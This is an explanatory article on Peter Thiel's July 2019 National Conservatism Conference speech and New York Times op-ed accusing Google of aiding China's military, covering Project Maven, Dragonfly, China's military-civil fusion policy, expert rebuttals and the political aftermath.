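# Peter Thiel's 2019 National Conservatism Conference speech on Google, China and AI

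## Google, the Pentagon and China before the speech

On 14 July 2019 the technology investor Peter Thiel gave a keynote speech at the first National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's military rather than America's, and wanted the FBI and the CIA to question the company about it. The speech is remembered partly because President Donald Trump took it up within two days, promising his administration would "take a look", according to Bloomberg News' *Trump says he will look at Thiel's treason accusations on Google* (2019). It was also an early attempt from the nationalist right to treat AI as a weapon and ask which country AI companies serve.

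### The conference

National conservatism is a movement on the right that puts the interests and traditions of the nation above free markets and international institutions. Its conference, known as NatCon, is run by the Edmund Burke Foundation, which was founded in January 2019, according to DeSmog's profile, *The Edmund Burke Foundation*. The foundation's chairman was Yoram Hazony, an Israeli philosopher who had published *The Virtue of Nationalism* the year before. He hosted the conference with David Brog, a former director of the lobby group Christians United for Israel. The National Interest's *Will Nationalism Become the New Credo of the GOP?* reported that over three hundred people attended the event at the Ritz-Carlton hotel. Thiel was a keynote speaker, along with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, Trump's national security adviser John Bolton, and Josh Hawley, a first-term Republican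 senator from Missouri.

The organisers wanted to give Trump's nationalism a body of ideas and an institution. Their statement of aims, which Van Maren reproduced in *Conservatives gather in Washington, D.C. to hammer out a new “conservative nationalism”*, described nationalism as "a commitment to a world of independent nations". It set the new movement against "purist libertarianism" and political theories based on race. Brog told any white nationalists in the ballroom to leave. Critics doubted that the conference had kept racial politics out. Stelzenmüller (2019) noted in *National conservatism is coming for Washington* that a law professor at the conference had argued for favouring white immigrants over others.

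The conference's break with free-market conservatism was the part that mattered most for Google. Since the 1960s, most of the American conservative movement had accepted "fusionism", an uneasy alliance between libertarians, who wanted a small state and free trade, and traditionalists, who cared more about religion and family. Hazony announced the end of that alliance, declaring independence from neoconservatism, neoliberalism, libertarianism and classical liberalism. Carlson's talk was titled "Big business hates your family", and Wiseman (2019), who covered the event for the website UnHerd, summarised its argument as saying that business, not government, was now the main threat to the way Americans want to live. Attendees also voted for a motion in favour of an American industrial policy. Time quoted J.D. Vance, then known for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, as complaining that "conservatives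 have outsourced our economic policy to libertarians".

The conference audience had come to hear that companies owe something to the nation. A Republican audience of the 1990s would probably have heard a call for federal agents to question a successful American company as an attack on free enterprise. Hazony told Bloomberg that the programme did not centre on technology but that he expected the risks from Google and Facebook to come up repeatedly. China came up just as often. Speakers regretted its admission to the World Trade Organization, and Bolton said that it had played the organisation "like a fiddle for twenty years". Libertarians outside the hall immediately saw the danger in these views. In *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'*, published in the magazine Reason, Doherty (2019) wrote that Thiel's version of national conservatism amounted to using state power to punish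 his enemies.

### Thiel's position

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, where he still sat on the board in 2019. He was one of the few prominent Silicon Valley figures who had backed Trump early. Bloomberg News' *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts* reported that his endorsement at the 2016 Republican convention and his $1.25 million donation gave Trump some credibility in the technology industry. Thiel had also donated to Hawley, who investigated Google in 2017 as Missouri's attorney general, and his former chief of staff, Michael Kratsios, was the government's chief technology officer, as Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* pointed out.

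Thiel was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, so he had known one of Google's main AI groups from its first years. He had co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and armed forces, and his venture capital firm backed Anduril, a defence start-up that builds surveillance towers and drones. When he attacked Google, he was a director of Facebook, its chief rival in online advertising, and a part-owner of two companies that wanted Pentagon business. He therefore had a commercial reason to want Washington to distrust Google, whether or not his charge was true.

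### Three decisions at Google

The charge drew on three things that Google had done since late 2017, two of them in China and one in the United States.

On 13 December 2017, at a developers' event in Shanghai, Google announced the Google AI China Center, a group in Beijing that would do basic research in AI. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, gave reasons in *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017) that were mostly about talent. Chinese researchers had made up most of the winning teams in the previous three years of the ImageNet Challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Chinese authors had written 43 percent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015. Li also wrote that "the science of AI has no borders" and that a breakthrough in Beijing would benefit people everywhere as much as one in California.

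Li gave no staff number but wrote that Google had already hired "some top experts" and would build up the team over the coming months. She said the centre would also pay for conferences and workshops in China. In a note since added to the announcement, Google says the centre was small and closed after two years. Chinese companies were also setting up AI laboratories in the United States. Vanian (2017), in *Google Plans Big AI Push in China*, noted that the Chinese search company Baidu already ran one in Silicon Valley and that Tencent, another large Chinese company, had announced one for Seattle.

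The American decision concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch, and Google supplied some of the software to analyse it. When this became widely known inside the company in early 2018, thousands of employees protested and told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that Google should not be in the business of war. Google responded that the software only flagged images for a person to review and had no offensive use. The staff were not persuaded, and in June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the contract. That month, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons but allowed other work with the armed forces.

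Google applied the principles again soon afterwards when it dropped a bid for a Pentagon cloud-storage contract, saying the work might conflict with them, CBS News reported in *Top US General*. But Google was still offering the Pentagon cloud storage and some limited AI services in 2019, according to Government Executive, which also found that DeepMind, later a main target of the speech, had no part in Maven.

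Project Dragonfly was Google's plan for a search engine that would censor its results to satisfy the Chinese government. It would have brought Google's search service back to mainland China, where the company had withdrawn it in 2010 over censorship and hacking. The public learned of the project in August 2018 from documents leaked to the news site The Intercept, and Pichai told Congress that December that over a hundred people had worked on it at one point. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions about our work". Pichai justified the project by the size of the market. In October 2018 he called China "a wonderful, innovative market" and said that with so many users there Google felt obliged to "take a longer-term view". By March 2019 Google said it had no plans to launch the service and was not working on it,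 according to Fox Business' *Google directly benefiting Chinese military, says top US general*.

Together, the decisions looked bad for Google, which had turned down its own country's military on grounds of conscience while planning to censor search results for Beijing. But both Chinese projects were civilian. Dragonfly was a consumer product, objectionable because of what it would have hidden from Chinese citizens, and the Beijing laboratory did basic research of the kind that companies usually publish. A critic who claimed that Google was helping the Chinese army therefore had to explain how civilian work ends up in military hands.

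### How civilian research becomes a military question

That account drew on two ideas. Dual-use technology, such as nuclear fission or machine learning, has both civilian and military uses. Military-civil fusion, which Thiel calls "civil-military fusion", is China's policy of moving technology and resources between civilian bodies and the armed forces.

A month after the Beijing announcement, MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) explained why the dual-use problem is harder in AI than in most fields. A company can refuse to sell a finished product to the police, but it has much less control over how basic research is used, because the same advances in neural networks serve very different ends. The improvements that let DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go could also help a security camera pick out faces in a crowded railway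 station. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. The founders of China's leading facial-recognition companies had all done research at American-run laboratories or universities. Much of the best work is also openly published, so a result from Berkeley can improve surveillance in Beijing without being stolen.

This argument both supports and weakens the worry about Google. If knowledge leaks through publication and hiring wherever the research is done, a laboratory in Beijing adds only a little to what China could get from one in California. MacroPolo drew roughly that conclusion, adding that China's own experts and security services already had the tools for a comprehensive surveillance state. It also considered the possible benefits of faster research, including safer cars and new medicines. Like most early critics of the laboratory, MacroPolo was concerned about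 the Chinese police state, and it did not discuss the army at any length.

### The complaint reaches the White House

Within weeks of Google's announcement, Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, asked how the company would keep its research out of the hands of China's security services. In 2018 Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had set up Project Maven, warned that the Chinese armed forces would use whatever the Beijing laboratory produced, according to ITPro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military*. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and America's most senior military officer, spoke at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, in November 2018. He objected to American companies that would share their technology in China but would not work with the Pentagon, according to The National Interest's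 *Google Is 'Helping' China's People's Liberation Army Says U.S. Chairman*.

Dunford named Google at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the defence budget on 14 March 2019, four months before Thiel's speech. Patrick Shanahan, the acting secretary of defence, had written in his prepared testimony that "some U.S. companies" had ethical worries about working with his department while they continued to work in China. When asked which companies he meant, Shanahan said he was talking about Google, as Doubleday (2019) reported in *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*.

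Hawley then pressed both men, and his office published the transcript as *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit”* (2019). The senator asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that "at least indirectly" benefited the Chinese government. Shanahan said he had not heard the word "refuse", but there was "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". Dunford, who had been nodding, said that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military". He added that "indirect" was perhaps not a full description, and that "it's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military".

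The office's summary of the exchange says both officials confirmed a direct benefit, but in the transcript only Dunford uses the phrase, after correcting himself mid-answer. He did not name a product, a paper or a contract. Shanahan described the Chinese system. The Week's *Google doing business in China is reluctant to work with Pentagon* (2019) quoted him on "the fusion of commercial business with military" and on China's state-owned sector, which he valued at $5 trillion. He told the senators that technology developed in the civilian world passes to the military, and that "it's a direct pipeline". Dunford gave a similar explanation a week later at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He said companies that do business in China typically have to accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the army. Both men inferred what was happening with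 Google from how they believed China treats companies in general.

Two days after the general's remark about indirect benefit, Trump made the accusation without the qualification or the reasoning. "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U.S.", he wrote on Twitter on 16 March, in a message that Gizmodo (2019) reproduced in full. "Terrible!" He also claimed that the company had helped Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election. TechNode's *Google denies working with the Chinese military after Trump criticism* (2019) reported Google's denial.

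The president then seemed to change his mind. After meeting Pichai on 27 March, he announced that Google's chief executive was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military", according to NTD's *Trump Says Google Is Committed to US Not Chinese Military* (2019). Hawley was not satisfied. In a letter to Pichai dated 28 March, which his office released under the heading *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google* (2019), he asked the company to explain its work in China to the public as well as to the president. The letter combined complaints about the Beijing laboratory, Dragonfly and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. Hawley was more careful than Trump had been about Google's link to the Chinese military, writing that Chinese military and intelligence services might "possibly" use the AI Google was developing in China.

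## What Thiel argued in the speech and the op-ed

Thiel criticized Google at the conference on 14 July and again in the New York Times on 1 August. In the speech he accused the company of choosing to work with the Chinese military. He wrote in the article that Google was naïve about China, where he said the army has a right to all research done in the country. The article is easier to check because it depends on a claim about Chinese policy that specialists have studied.

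### From Star Trek to the Manhattan Project

Gizmodo reported that the conference schedule listed the speech as "The Star Trek Computer Is Not Enough". There seems to be no official transcript, so the wording comes from press reports and a listener's notes, though the Ricochet podcast episode *A Nationalist Revival* includes audio excerpts. Reporters quoted Thiel's accusation against Google almost identically but paid less attention to the argument that led up to it.

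Thiel began with his old complaint that computing had advanced quickly while the physical world had hardly changed. In the TV series Star Trek, the crew can ask the ship's computer any question, and Google aimed to build such a computer. But the crew also have starships and a machine that teleports them, so a computer that answers every question would leave most of that future unbuilt. Doherty disliked nearly everything else in the speech but thought this complaint was probably valid, though he mocked Thiel for seeming to believe that teleportation was close if Google concentrated on it.

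Thiel then turned to DeepMind. He wanted people to think of its kind of AI as a potential "military weapon", according to *Billionaire investor Peter Thiel takes aim at Google*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. He compared it to nuclear fission, another dual-use technology. The physicists of the 1940s had debated what their work was for, and he said Silicon Valley had been "a lot more dishonest" about it than they were.

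Google's employees had held a similar debate a year earlier, over Project Maven. But Thiel was talking about DeepMind, which had no part in Maven, so that debate is only a partial answer to his complaint.

Much of the speech had nothing to do with AI. Thiel judged each policy by whether it was good for the United States, and concluded that free trade, the universities and most of its recent wars were not. He proposed tariffs of 25 percent on Chinese goods as a starting point, suggested presenting them as a carbon tax because China pollutes heavily, and wanted to keep firm believers in free trade out of trade policy. He said that people who feared automation were really afraid of globalisation. He argued that universities should lose their non-profit status, pay for unpaid student loans and in some cases face prosecution for fraud. He praised Trump for keeping out of foolish wars but also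 said, according to Doherty, that the Iraq war might have passed his test if American companies had got the oil.

### Three questions for Google

Thiel had three questions for Google, and he wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask them in a "not excessively gentle manner". Doherty wrote that the audience laughed and clapped at that. The first question was how many foreign intelligence agencies had "infiltrated your Manhattan Project for AI". The second was whether Google's senior managers thought Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them. The third was whether this was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military" rather than the American one.

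He also suggested how the managers might have reasoned. Perhaps they thought that spies would steal through the back door whatever Google did not send "out the front door", as The Federalist's *Peter Thiel Calls For Google To Be Investigated For Treason*, a sympathetic account from the conference, reported. Written out in full, the reasoning would be:

1. Chinese intelligence has infiltrated Google so thoroughly that it can steal whatever the company develops.
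2. The Chinese military will therefore get the technology whether or not Google cooperates.
3. Google loses nothing by handing over what China would steal anyway, and it may gain something in return, such as access to the Chinese market.
4. So Google may as well work with the Chinese military.

Thiel did not state the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it. He attributed the reasoning to Google's managers and called it "bad" and "short-term". He was right that it is bad, because theft is slow and often incomplete, while open cooperation also passes on the skills of the people who built the technology. But he gave no evidence that anyone at Google had thought this way.

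The bigger problem is that nobody had shown that Google made the decision the theory explains. In his question about the Chinese military, Thiel assumed that Google was working with it and asked only about the motive. A manager who replied "no, that was not the reason" would seem to admit that Google was doing the work. Thiel's best support was General Dunford's Senate testimony in March. But Dunford was talking about a benefit to the Chinese military, which an army can get from a company's work without the company intending it or knowing about it. Thiel was claiming that Google had chosen to work with the Chinese military, and he could not speak of treason without such a choice.

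The infiltration charge had even less evidence behind it. Gizmodo found no public reports that foreign agencies had infiltrated Google, and could not tell whether Thiel knew something through Palantir. Axios' *Thiel's Google charge opens new line of attack on tech* (2019) noted that nobody had backed up the accusations, and that phrasing them as questions let the accusers spread suspicion without having to answer for it. Robert Spalding, a former senior director for strategy on Trump's National Security Council staff, told Axios that China relied less on infiltration than on using the free market to its advantage. The infiltration theory also makes the Beijing laboratory unimportant, because closing a small research group in China would have protected very little if spies could already take everything from Google's offices in California.

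When Thiel repeated the charge on Fox News the next day, he asked why Google was working "with Communist China and not the U.S." This version was easier to defend, since Google did have a laboratory in Beijing, but it no longer mentioned the Chinese military. Joe Lonsdale, who had co-founded Palantir with Thiel, argued on CNBC that anyone working in China has to work for the state, because "Everything in China is the government". Axios pointed out that this would make every Chinese citizen a government spy. A more careful argument would have to show how research passes from a civilian laboratory to the army, which Thiel tried to do in the New York Times.

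### The op-ed

*Good for Google, Bad for America* (Thiel, 2019) opens with Thiel recalling that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, described the company to him in 2010 as a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Thiel wrote that he had taken this for "figurative grandiosity" but now thought he should have taken it as a warning, because foreign governments had taken it literally. He added that they had paid particular attention since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

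He then dismissed DeepMind's main goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He wrote that the company had been going three times as long as the original Manhattan Project and was "not clearly any closer" to AGI. He told readers to "forget the sci-fi fantasy" and look at ordinary tasks AI could already do, such as computer vision and data analysis. An army could use these to gain an intelligence advantage or break through an enemy's cyber defences. He therefore expected generals to be the first users of machine learning, as they had been of nuclear fission.

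In the op-ed, Thiel stated flatly that "A.I. is a military technology". In the speech, as reporters quoted it, he had called it only a potential weapon. He conceded in the op-ed that AI is dual-use and has civilian uses too, and complained that people who pit a single "A.I." against all of humanity had lost sight of this.

Thiel made his case more practical by dismissing AGI, since he no longer needed anyone to believe in a machine that could answer every question. But this also made DeepMind less relevant. If the military value lies in computer vision and data analysis, many companies and universities have the same technology and publish much of it. Thiel called DeepMind the "crown jewel" of Google's AI work but did not describe any DeepMind research that had gone to the Beijing laboratory.

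To show that work in China could help the army, Thiel quoted Ash Carter, Barack Obama's former defence secretary: "If you're working in China, you don't know whether you're working on a project ..." The Washington Times (2019) reported that Carter said this on CNBC on 18 July in response to Thiel's own accusation, so the support was less independent than it looked coming from a member of a Democratic administration. Carter's experience at the Pentagon gives his opinion some weight, but he was not reporting a new fact about Google.

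Thiel wrote that "no intensive investigation is required to confirm this", although he had called for one by the FBI and the CIA less than three weeks earlier. He said it was enough to read the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party. Xi Jinping had added "civil-military fusion" to it in 2017, he wrote, and this principle "mandates" that the Chinese army gets a share in all research done in the country. Google had opened its laboratory in the same year.

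Thiel also attacked Google's reasons for going to China. Fei-Fei Li had written that AI and its benefits have no borders, and he asked how Google could say this about a country that had put a border around the internet. He thought Silicon Valley's cosmopolitanism was really an extreme parochialism among fortunate people who take no interest in other places. He saw the same attitude in American policy since 1971. Leaders had tolerated trade deficits with West Germany and Japan for strategic reasons during the Cold War, he argued, and then tolerated them with China after those reasons had gone. In his account, Wall Street profited as the dollars spent on imports came back to buy financial assets, while ordinary workers lost jobs and bargaining power.

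His verdict on Google was much milder than in July. He wrote that "perhaps the most charitable word" for opening the laboratory and leaving Maven would be naïve. That wording allows for harsher judgments, and he did not withdraw what he had said in July, but the article does not mention treason, spies or the FBI. It still argues that Google should have known where its research would go, which depends heavily on whether China really requires companies to share their research.

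### Whether China requires companies to share research

Two researchers who had studied China's policy of military-civil fusion closely disputed the op-ed's account of it. Elsa Kania, who researched Chinese military innovation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Helen Toner, the centre's director of strategy, discussed the op-ed on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. Kania said that the article "did not provide a very nuanced discussion". She described military-civil fusion as "quite aspirational", with plenty of activity and investment but limited results so far. She also saw some irony in the alarm about it, because China had copied much of the policy from the way the Pentagon works with American companies and universities.

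Toner also pointed out that the op-ed linked to an article on fusion by Lorand Laskai, a colleague of hers and Kania's, who had told them that Thiel had clearly not read it. The article supports this. Laskai wrote in *Civil-Military Fusion* that many observers assume the lines between state and private business in China to be "in effect frictionless", and that "the opposite is true". China's eleven big state-owned defence companies had cut themselves off from the rest of the economy. The Communist Party had set up committees inside technology companies such as Baidu and Tencent, but their work was still not easy to turn into military power. Dunford had relied on this kind of party presence to explain how Google's intellectual property would reach the army. Laskai did not think the policy harmless, though, and warned against dismissing it.

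Kania and Laskai answered Thiel at greater length in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found no law or constitutional rule that obliges companies to take part in fusion. The party constitution mentions fusion once, last in a list of seven strategies for party members to carry out, after sustainable development and rural revival. China's legislature had been working on a law to promote fusion, but the draft had made little progress by 2020, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the policy back.

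They were slightly unfair to Thiel on one point. They wrote that he had claimed an amendment to "China's constitution", and explained that the party's constitution is a separate document that binds only party members. Thiel had in fact named the party's constitution, but he was wrong to say that it "mandates" sharing. Others then made the claim stronger. Fox Business' *Google is sharing the 'crown jewel' of its AI efforts with China* said that China had "passed a law" requiring such sharing, and Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also spoke of a legal duty.

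Most Chinese companies appear to have had little to do with the army. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. The government was trying to attract more of them through over 35 investment funds with a planned total of more than $68.5 billion. It would hardly have needed these funds if it could order companies to give all their research to the military. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licences they needed to participate fully in defence work. That rule would presumably have kept a Google-owned laboratory out of formal defence contracts, but would not have stopped the army from reading its papers or hiring its staff.

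### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

Specialists also objected to calling AI a military technology. Kania, who studied its military uses, called it a general-purpose technology whose economic and social effects might well matter more than its military ones in the near term. She thought the term "arms race" was misleading for the same reason. Countries in an arms race build more and better versions of a particular weapon, but AI can be used in drones, logistics, intelligence and command systems, and also in hospitals. To judge who was winning, one would first have to decide whether the contest was between companies or countries, and whether they were competing to build AGI or to get the most economic benefit from existing tools.

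Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, made a similar argument that December. They wrote that machine learning is a "vast toolbox" of methods that can recognise objects in images or compose symphonies, and that AI "is not a strategic weapon". They expected it to bring only gradual improvements to drones and other existing military systems for the foreseeable future. They also worried that talk of a race would hinder negotiations with China on subjects such as preventing AI from causing problems in nuclear command. Hwang had led Google's public policy on AI, so he was hardly a neutral judge of an attack on the company, but Kania had no such tie and reached much the same view.

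Other researchers doubted that China was as strong in AI as talk of a race implied. Five days before the speech, Vanian (2019) interviewed Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*. Ding said that reports of China's lead in patents and papers left out how much less often researchers abroad cited that work. He feared that exaggerating China's strength would lead the United States to adopt bad policy.

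These objections only partly weaken Thiel's argument. He had conceded that AI is dual-use, and a general-purpose technology can still be very useful to an army, as electricity and computers are. Kania said that the Chinese military had taken AlphaGo's victory as a sign of what AI might do for tactics and command decisions, which supports his account of how foreign governments saw DeepMind. The objections are stronger against what he inferred from the label. If AI were a weapon in the way that a nuclear bomb is, any research in China would be a transfer of arms. But if it is a broad set of methods, one has to ask what research Google was doing there, with whom, and how the Chinese military could use it.

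Kania found some cause for concern. She said Google's research presence in China was fairly limited, but in a couple of cases a Google researcher had written a paper with a Chinese colleague on a sensitive subject such as target recognition. She wanted firm limits on work with institutions linked to the army, like the National University of Defense Technology. But she opposed a general ban on AI research in China because she thought a ban would harm American innovation, and she considered some of the criticism of Google unfair. Toner said the usual story, in which Google helped China's army and refused to help America's, was "highly oversimplified" and "pretty incorrect". Google still worked on projects for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

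### What a company in China can know

Thiel could have answered his critics by dropping the claim that all research done in China must be shared with the army and keeping Carter's remark. Carter said only that a company working there cannot tell whether the army is getting its research, which may be true even if no law requires sharing.

The CNAS paper supports him here. Kania and Laskai accepted that if the Chinese government or military wants a company's technology, it can force the company to hand it over even without a law requiring it. Several security laws also contain duties vague enough to cover almost any demand. Chinese companies sometimes resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for its user data, it delivered the data on paper. But these companies have no independent courts to protect them. Kania doubted on the podcast that a Chinese company would ever openly refuse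 the government, or that its employees could organise a protest like the one over Maven. A foreign company whose research passes to Chinese partners, or whose staff leave for Chinese firms, would have little chance of finding out what happened next.

Later evidence has also made fusion look more important than it did in 2019. Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that it would probably never be as seamless as the Communist Party hoped, but called it "a critical enabler of China's rise as a global military power". In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the CSET researchers McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese army awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 different organisations among the winners. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the army still led, but suppliers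 from outside the traditional defence sector had a significant share. The contracts show that the army was buying AI from a wide range of organisations, but they are not evidence about Google, whose Beijing laboratory had closed years before.

On this reading, Thiel had a reasonable argument for caution. A company that cannot find out where its research goes should think hard about what it studies in China and whom it works with, and a government may want to set rules for it. But not knowing whether one is helping an army is very different from deciding to help it, so the argument supports the word "naïve" far better than "treasonous". It also applies to many companies besides Google. As Axios pointed out, Microsoft was running a censored search engine in China at the time, and Apple also did business there.

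## The calls for an investigation and what came of them

Thiel wanted the FBI and the CIA to question Google. Within ten days of his speech, the president had promised to look into the matter, Google's chief executive had visited the White House, and the Treasury secretary had said on television that there was nothing to worry about. No news outlet appears to have reported that the FBI, the CIA or anyone else in government opened a formal investigation of the charge.

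### Two weeks in July

On Monday 15 July Thiel repeated his accusation on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme. The next morning the network's breakfast show played parts of the interview and Trump responded on Twitter, according to Lambe's *Mnuchin Pretty Much Put Trump's Investigation of Google 'Treason' to Rest*. Thiel had said "seemingly treasonous", but Trump wrote that Thiel "believes Google should be investigated for treason" and promised that his administration would take a look. He also called Thiel "a great and brilliant guy" who knew the subject better than anyone, in a tweet that The Hill's *Trump says administration will ‘take a look’ after Thiel raises concerns about* (2019) printed in full.

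Nobody explained what "taking a look" would involve. The Justice Department declined to comment, according to Fox News' *Trump suggests Google could be investigated for 'treason'* (2019). Google said that it did not work with the Chinese military. It also called the allegations baseless and questioned Thiel's motives, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 1 percent before the market opened but more than recovered the loss that morning, the Los Angeles Times (2019) noted.

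Trump also said that week that he might ask "various agencies, including perhaps our attorney general" to look into what he called a "very strong charge" (Hendel, 2019, *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). This was the closest he came to announcing a criminal inquiry.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met Trump and the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, at the White House on 22 July. Two days later Mnuchin told CNBC that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns. He said Google was doing only "very minimal open source work" in China, meaning work on software whose code anyone can read. He added that Google still did some work for the Pentagon. When the interviewer asked whether Thiel's comments were misguided, Mnuchin did not answer directly.

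Mnuchin's statement was reassuring, but he described very little checking. He said that he and Trump had "very direct discussions" with Pichai, and that Google "assured us" its work in China was limited. A chief executive can say what projects the company runs, and would take a serious risk by lying to the president about them. But he may not know whether foreign spies have infiltrated the company, and Mnuchin did not mention any investigation by the FBI, whose job is to find them. His statement therefore answered the charge that Google was working with China better than it answered the charge of infiltration.

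On 26 July Trump reopened the question, tweeting that there "may or may not be" national security concerns about Google and China and that "If there is a problem, we will find out about it." Government Executive read the tweet as contradicting Mnuchin. It was too vague to commit the government to anything, and the administration does not seem to have published any finding afterwards.

Axios had predicted that Republicans in Congress might ask technology companies a version of Thiel's questions at hearings that month. At a July hearing, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of public policy, told members of Congress that the company saw "no evidence" that Chinese spies had infiltrated it, according to Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant, Doesn’t Mention the Author Is a*. Senator Hawley had been pressing Google about China since March, but no committee appears to have opened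 an inquiry into infiltration or treason. The investigation of Google under way that summer was about competition, and Mnuchin endorsed it in the same CNBC interview.

### Why the charge was not treason

The US Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or siding with its enemies, "giving them Aid and Comfort", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A primer on treason, seditious conspiracy and the Constitution*. A court can convict only if two witnesses testify to the same open act or the accused confesses in court.

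The definition of treason is narrow because its drafters knew how English kings had used the charge. Stephen Vladeck, a constitutional law professor at the University of Texas, said in CBS News' *Trump says he'll look at Peter Thiel's accusation that Google is committing* that "treason was whatever the king said it was". The UC Davis School of Law's *Sorry, Donald Trump Jr. is Not a Traitor* concerns a different accusation, but it explains that the drafters deliberately left out many political offences.

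Thiel's charge of treason fails because China was not legally an enemy of the United States. CBS News explained that the term "enemies" covers countries against which Congress has declared war, though some scholars want it to cover cyberwarfare too. In 2019 the United States had a trade dispute with China but was not at war with it, and Vladeck said there was "a difference between competitors and enemies". Even a signed contract between Google and the Chinese army would not have been treason. Treason also requires an intention to betray one's country, and nobody had shown that Google's managers had one.

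Other crimes are closer to what Thiel described. Traditional espionage means passing secret defence information to a foreign power. Economic espionage means stealing a company's trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and each count carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years and requires no link to a foreign state. But trade secret laws protect the owner, so Google could not break them by giving away its own research.

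Export-control law fits better, because it covers companies that share their own technology as well as people who steal it. Companies need a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to some countries or customers. A company that secretly supplied a foreign army with controlled technology could be guilty of a serious crime. However, the rules generally exempt basic research that scientists publish openly, which was the kind of work Google had announced for Beijing. An official who wanted to test Thiel's charge could have asked what unpublished technology Google had sent to China, who had received it, and whether it needed a licence.

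Thiel's use of "treasonous" is harder to defend as a moral judgment because, in the same speech, he wanted federal agents to question Google. On its own, the word can fairly be read in a moral sense, and he hedged it with "seemingly".

### The reactions on the right and in the press

The Federalist had reported the speech sympathetically, but libertarians were hostile. Doherty had once considered Thiel roughly a libertarian, because he had paid for research into "seasteading", the building of new communities at sea, and for a political committee that backed the libertarian Republican Ron Paul. After the speech, Doherty concluded that Thiel had abandoned the idea that liberty is good in general.

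Doherty mainly objected to the test that Thiel applied to every policy, which was whether it is good for the United States. He argued that a nation has no single interest. In practice, he said, the "national interest" becomes the interest of whoever is best at getting the government to act, and talk of the nation disguises this. He accepted that Chinese companies and officials commit crimes, including intellectual property theft. But he thought tariffs would hurt American customers more than they would change China, and pointed out that nobody believes trade barriers between American states would make Americans richer.

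The events of July gave Doherty's objection some support, since a political donor accused a rival company on television and the president promised action the next morning without asking for evidence. But the objection does not rebut the charge itself. If an American company really were arming a foreign power, the government would have good reason to stop it, even if the accuser stood to profit.

Others thought Thiel had misread ordinary business decisions. Darrell West, the founding director of the Center for Technology Innovation, told CBS News that the comments were "ridiculous". He said Google had defensible business reasons both for its talks about returning to China and for its reluctance to build AI for defence. Government Executive pointed out that DeepMind, which Thiel had called Google's Manhattan Project, worked with neither the American nor the Chinese military, and that its founder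 had signed a pledge not to work on autonomous weapons. It agreed that officials should ask serious questions about technology partnerships with China, but said these were not the questions Thiel was asking.

### Thiel's conflict of interest

When the New York Times published Thiel's op-ed on 1 August, the note at the end described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor". Gizmodo complained that readers should have known he sat on the board of Facebook, which together with Google had about 60 percent of the American online advertising market. It also complained that the article did not mention Palantir, which had a lucrative Pentagon contract. The Times then changed the note to mention Facebook and Palantir. Gizmodo disclosed that it had an interest of its own, because Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company, Gawker Media.

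The complaint about disclosure was fair. CBS News noted that Palantir had won an $800 million Army contract after Google turned down defence work. In the speech, Thiel had at least hinted at his interests, saying there were "reasons you might understand" for his picking on Google. Readers of the op-ed got no such hint until the Times changed its note. Some critics went further and accused him of stirring up the trade war to benefit his own business, according to Su (2019) in *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration*. Su also thought his comments reflected a real change, as growing distrust made American companies reconsider their safeguards when working with Chinese partners.

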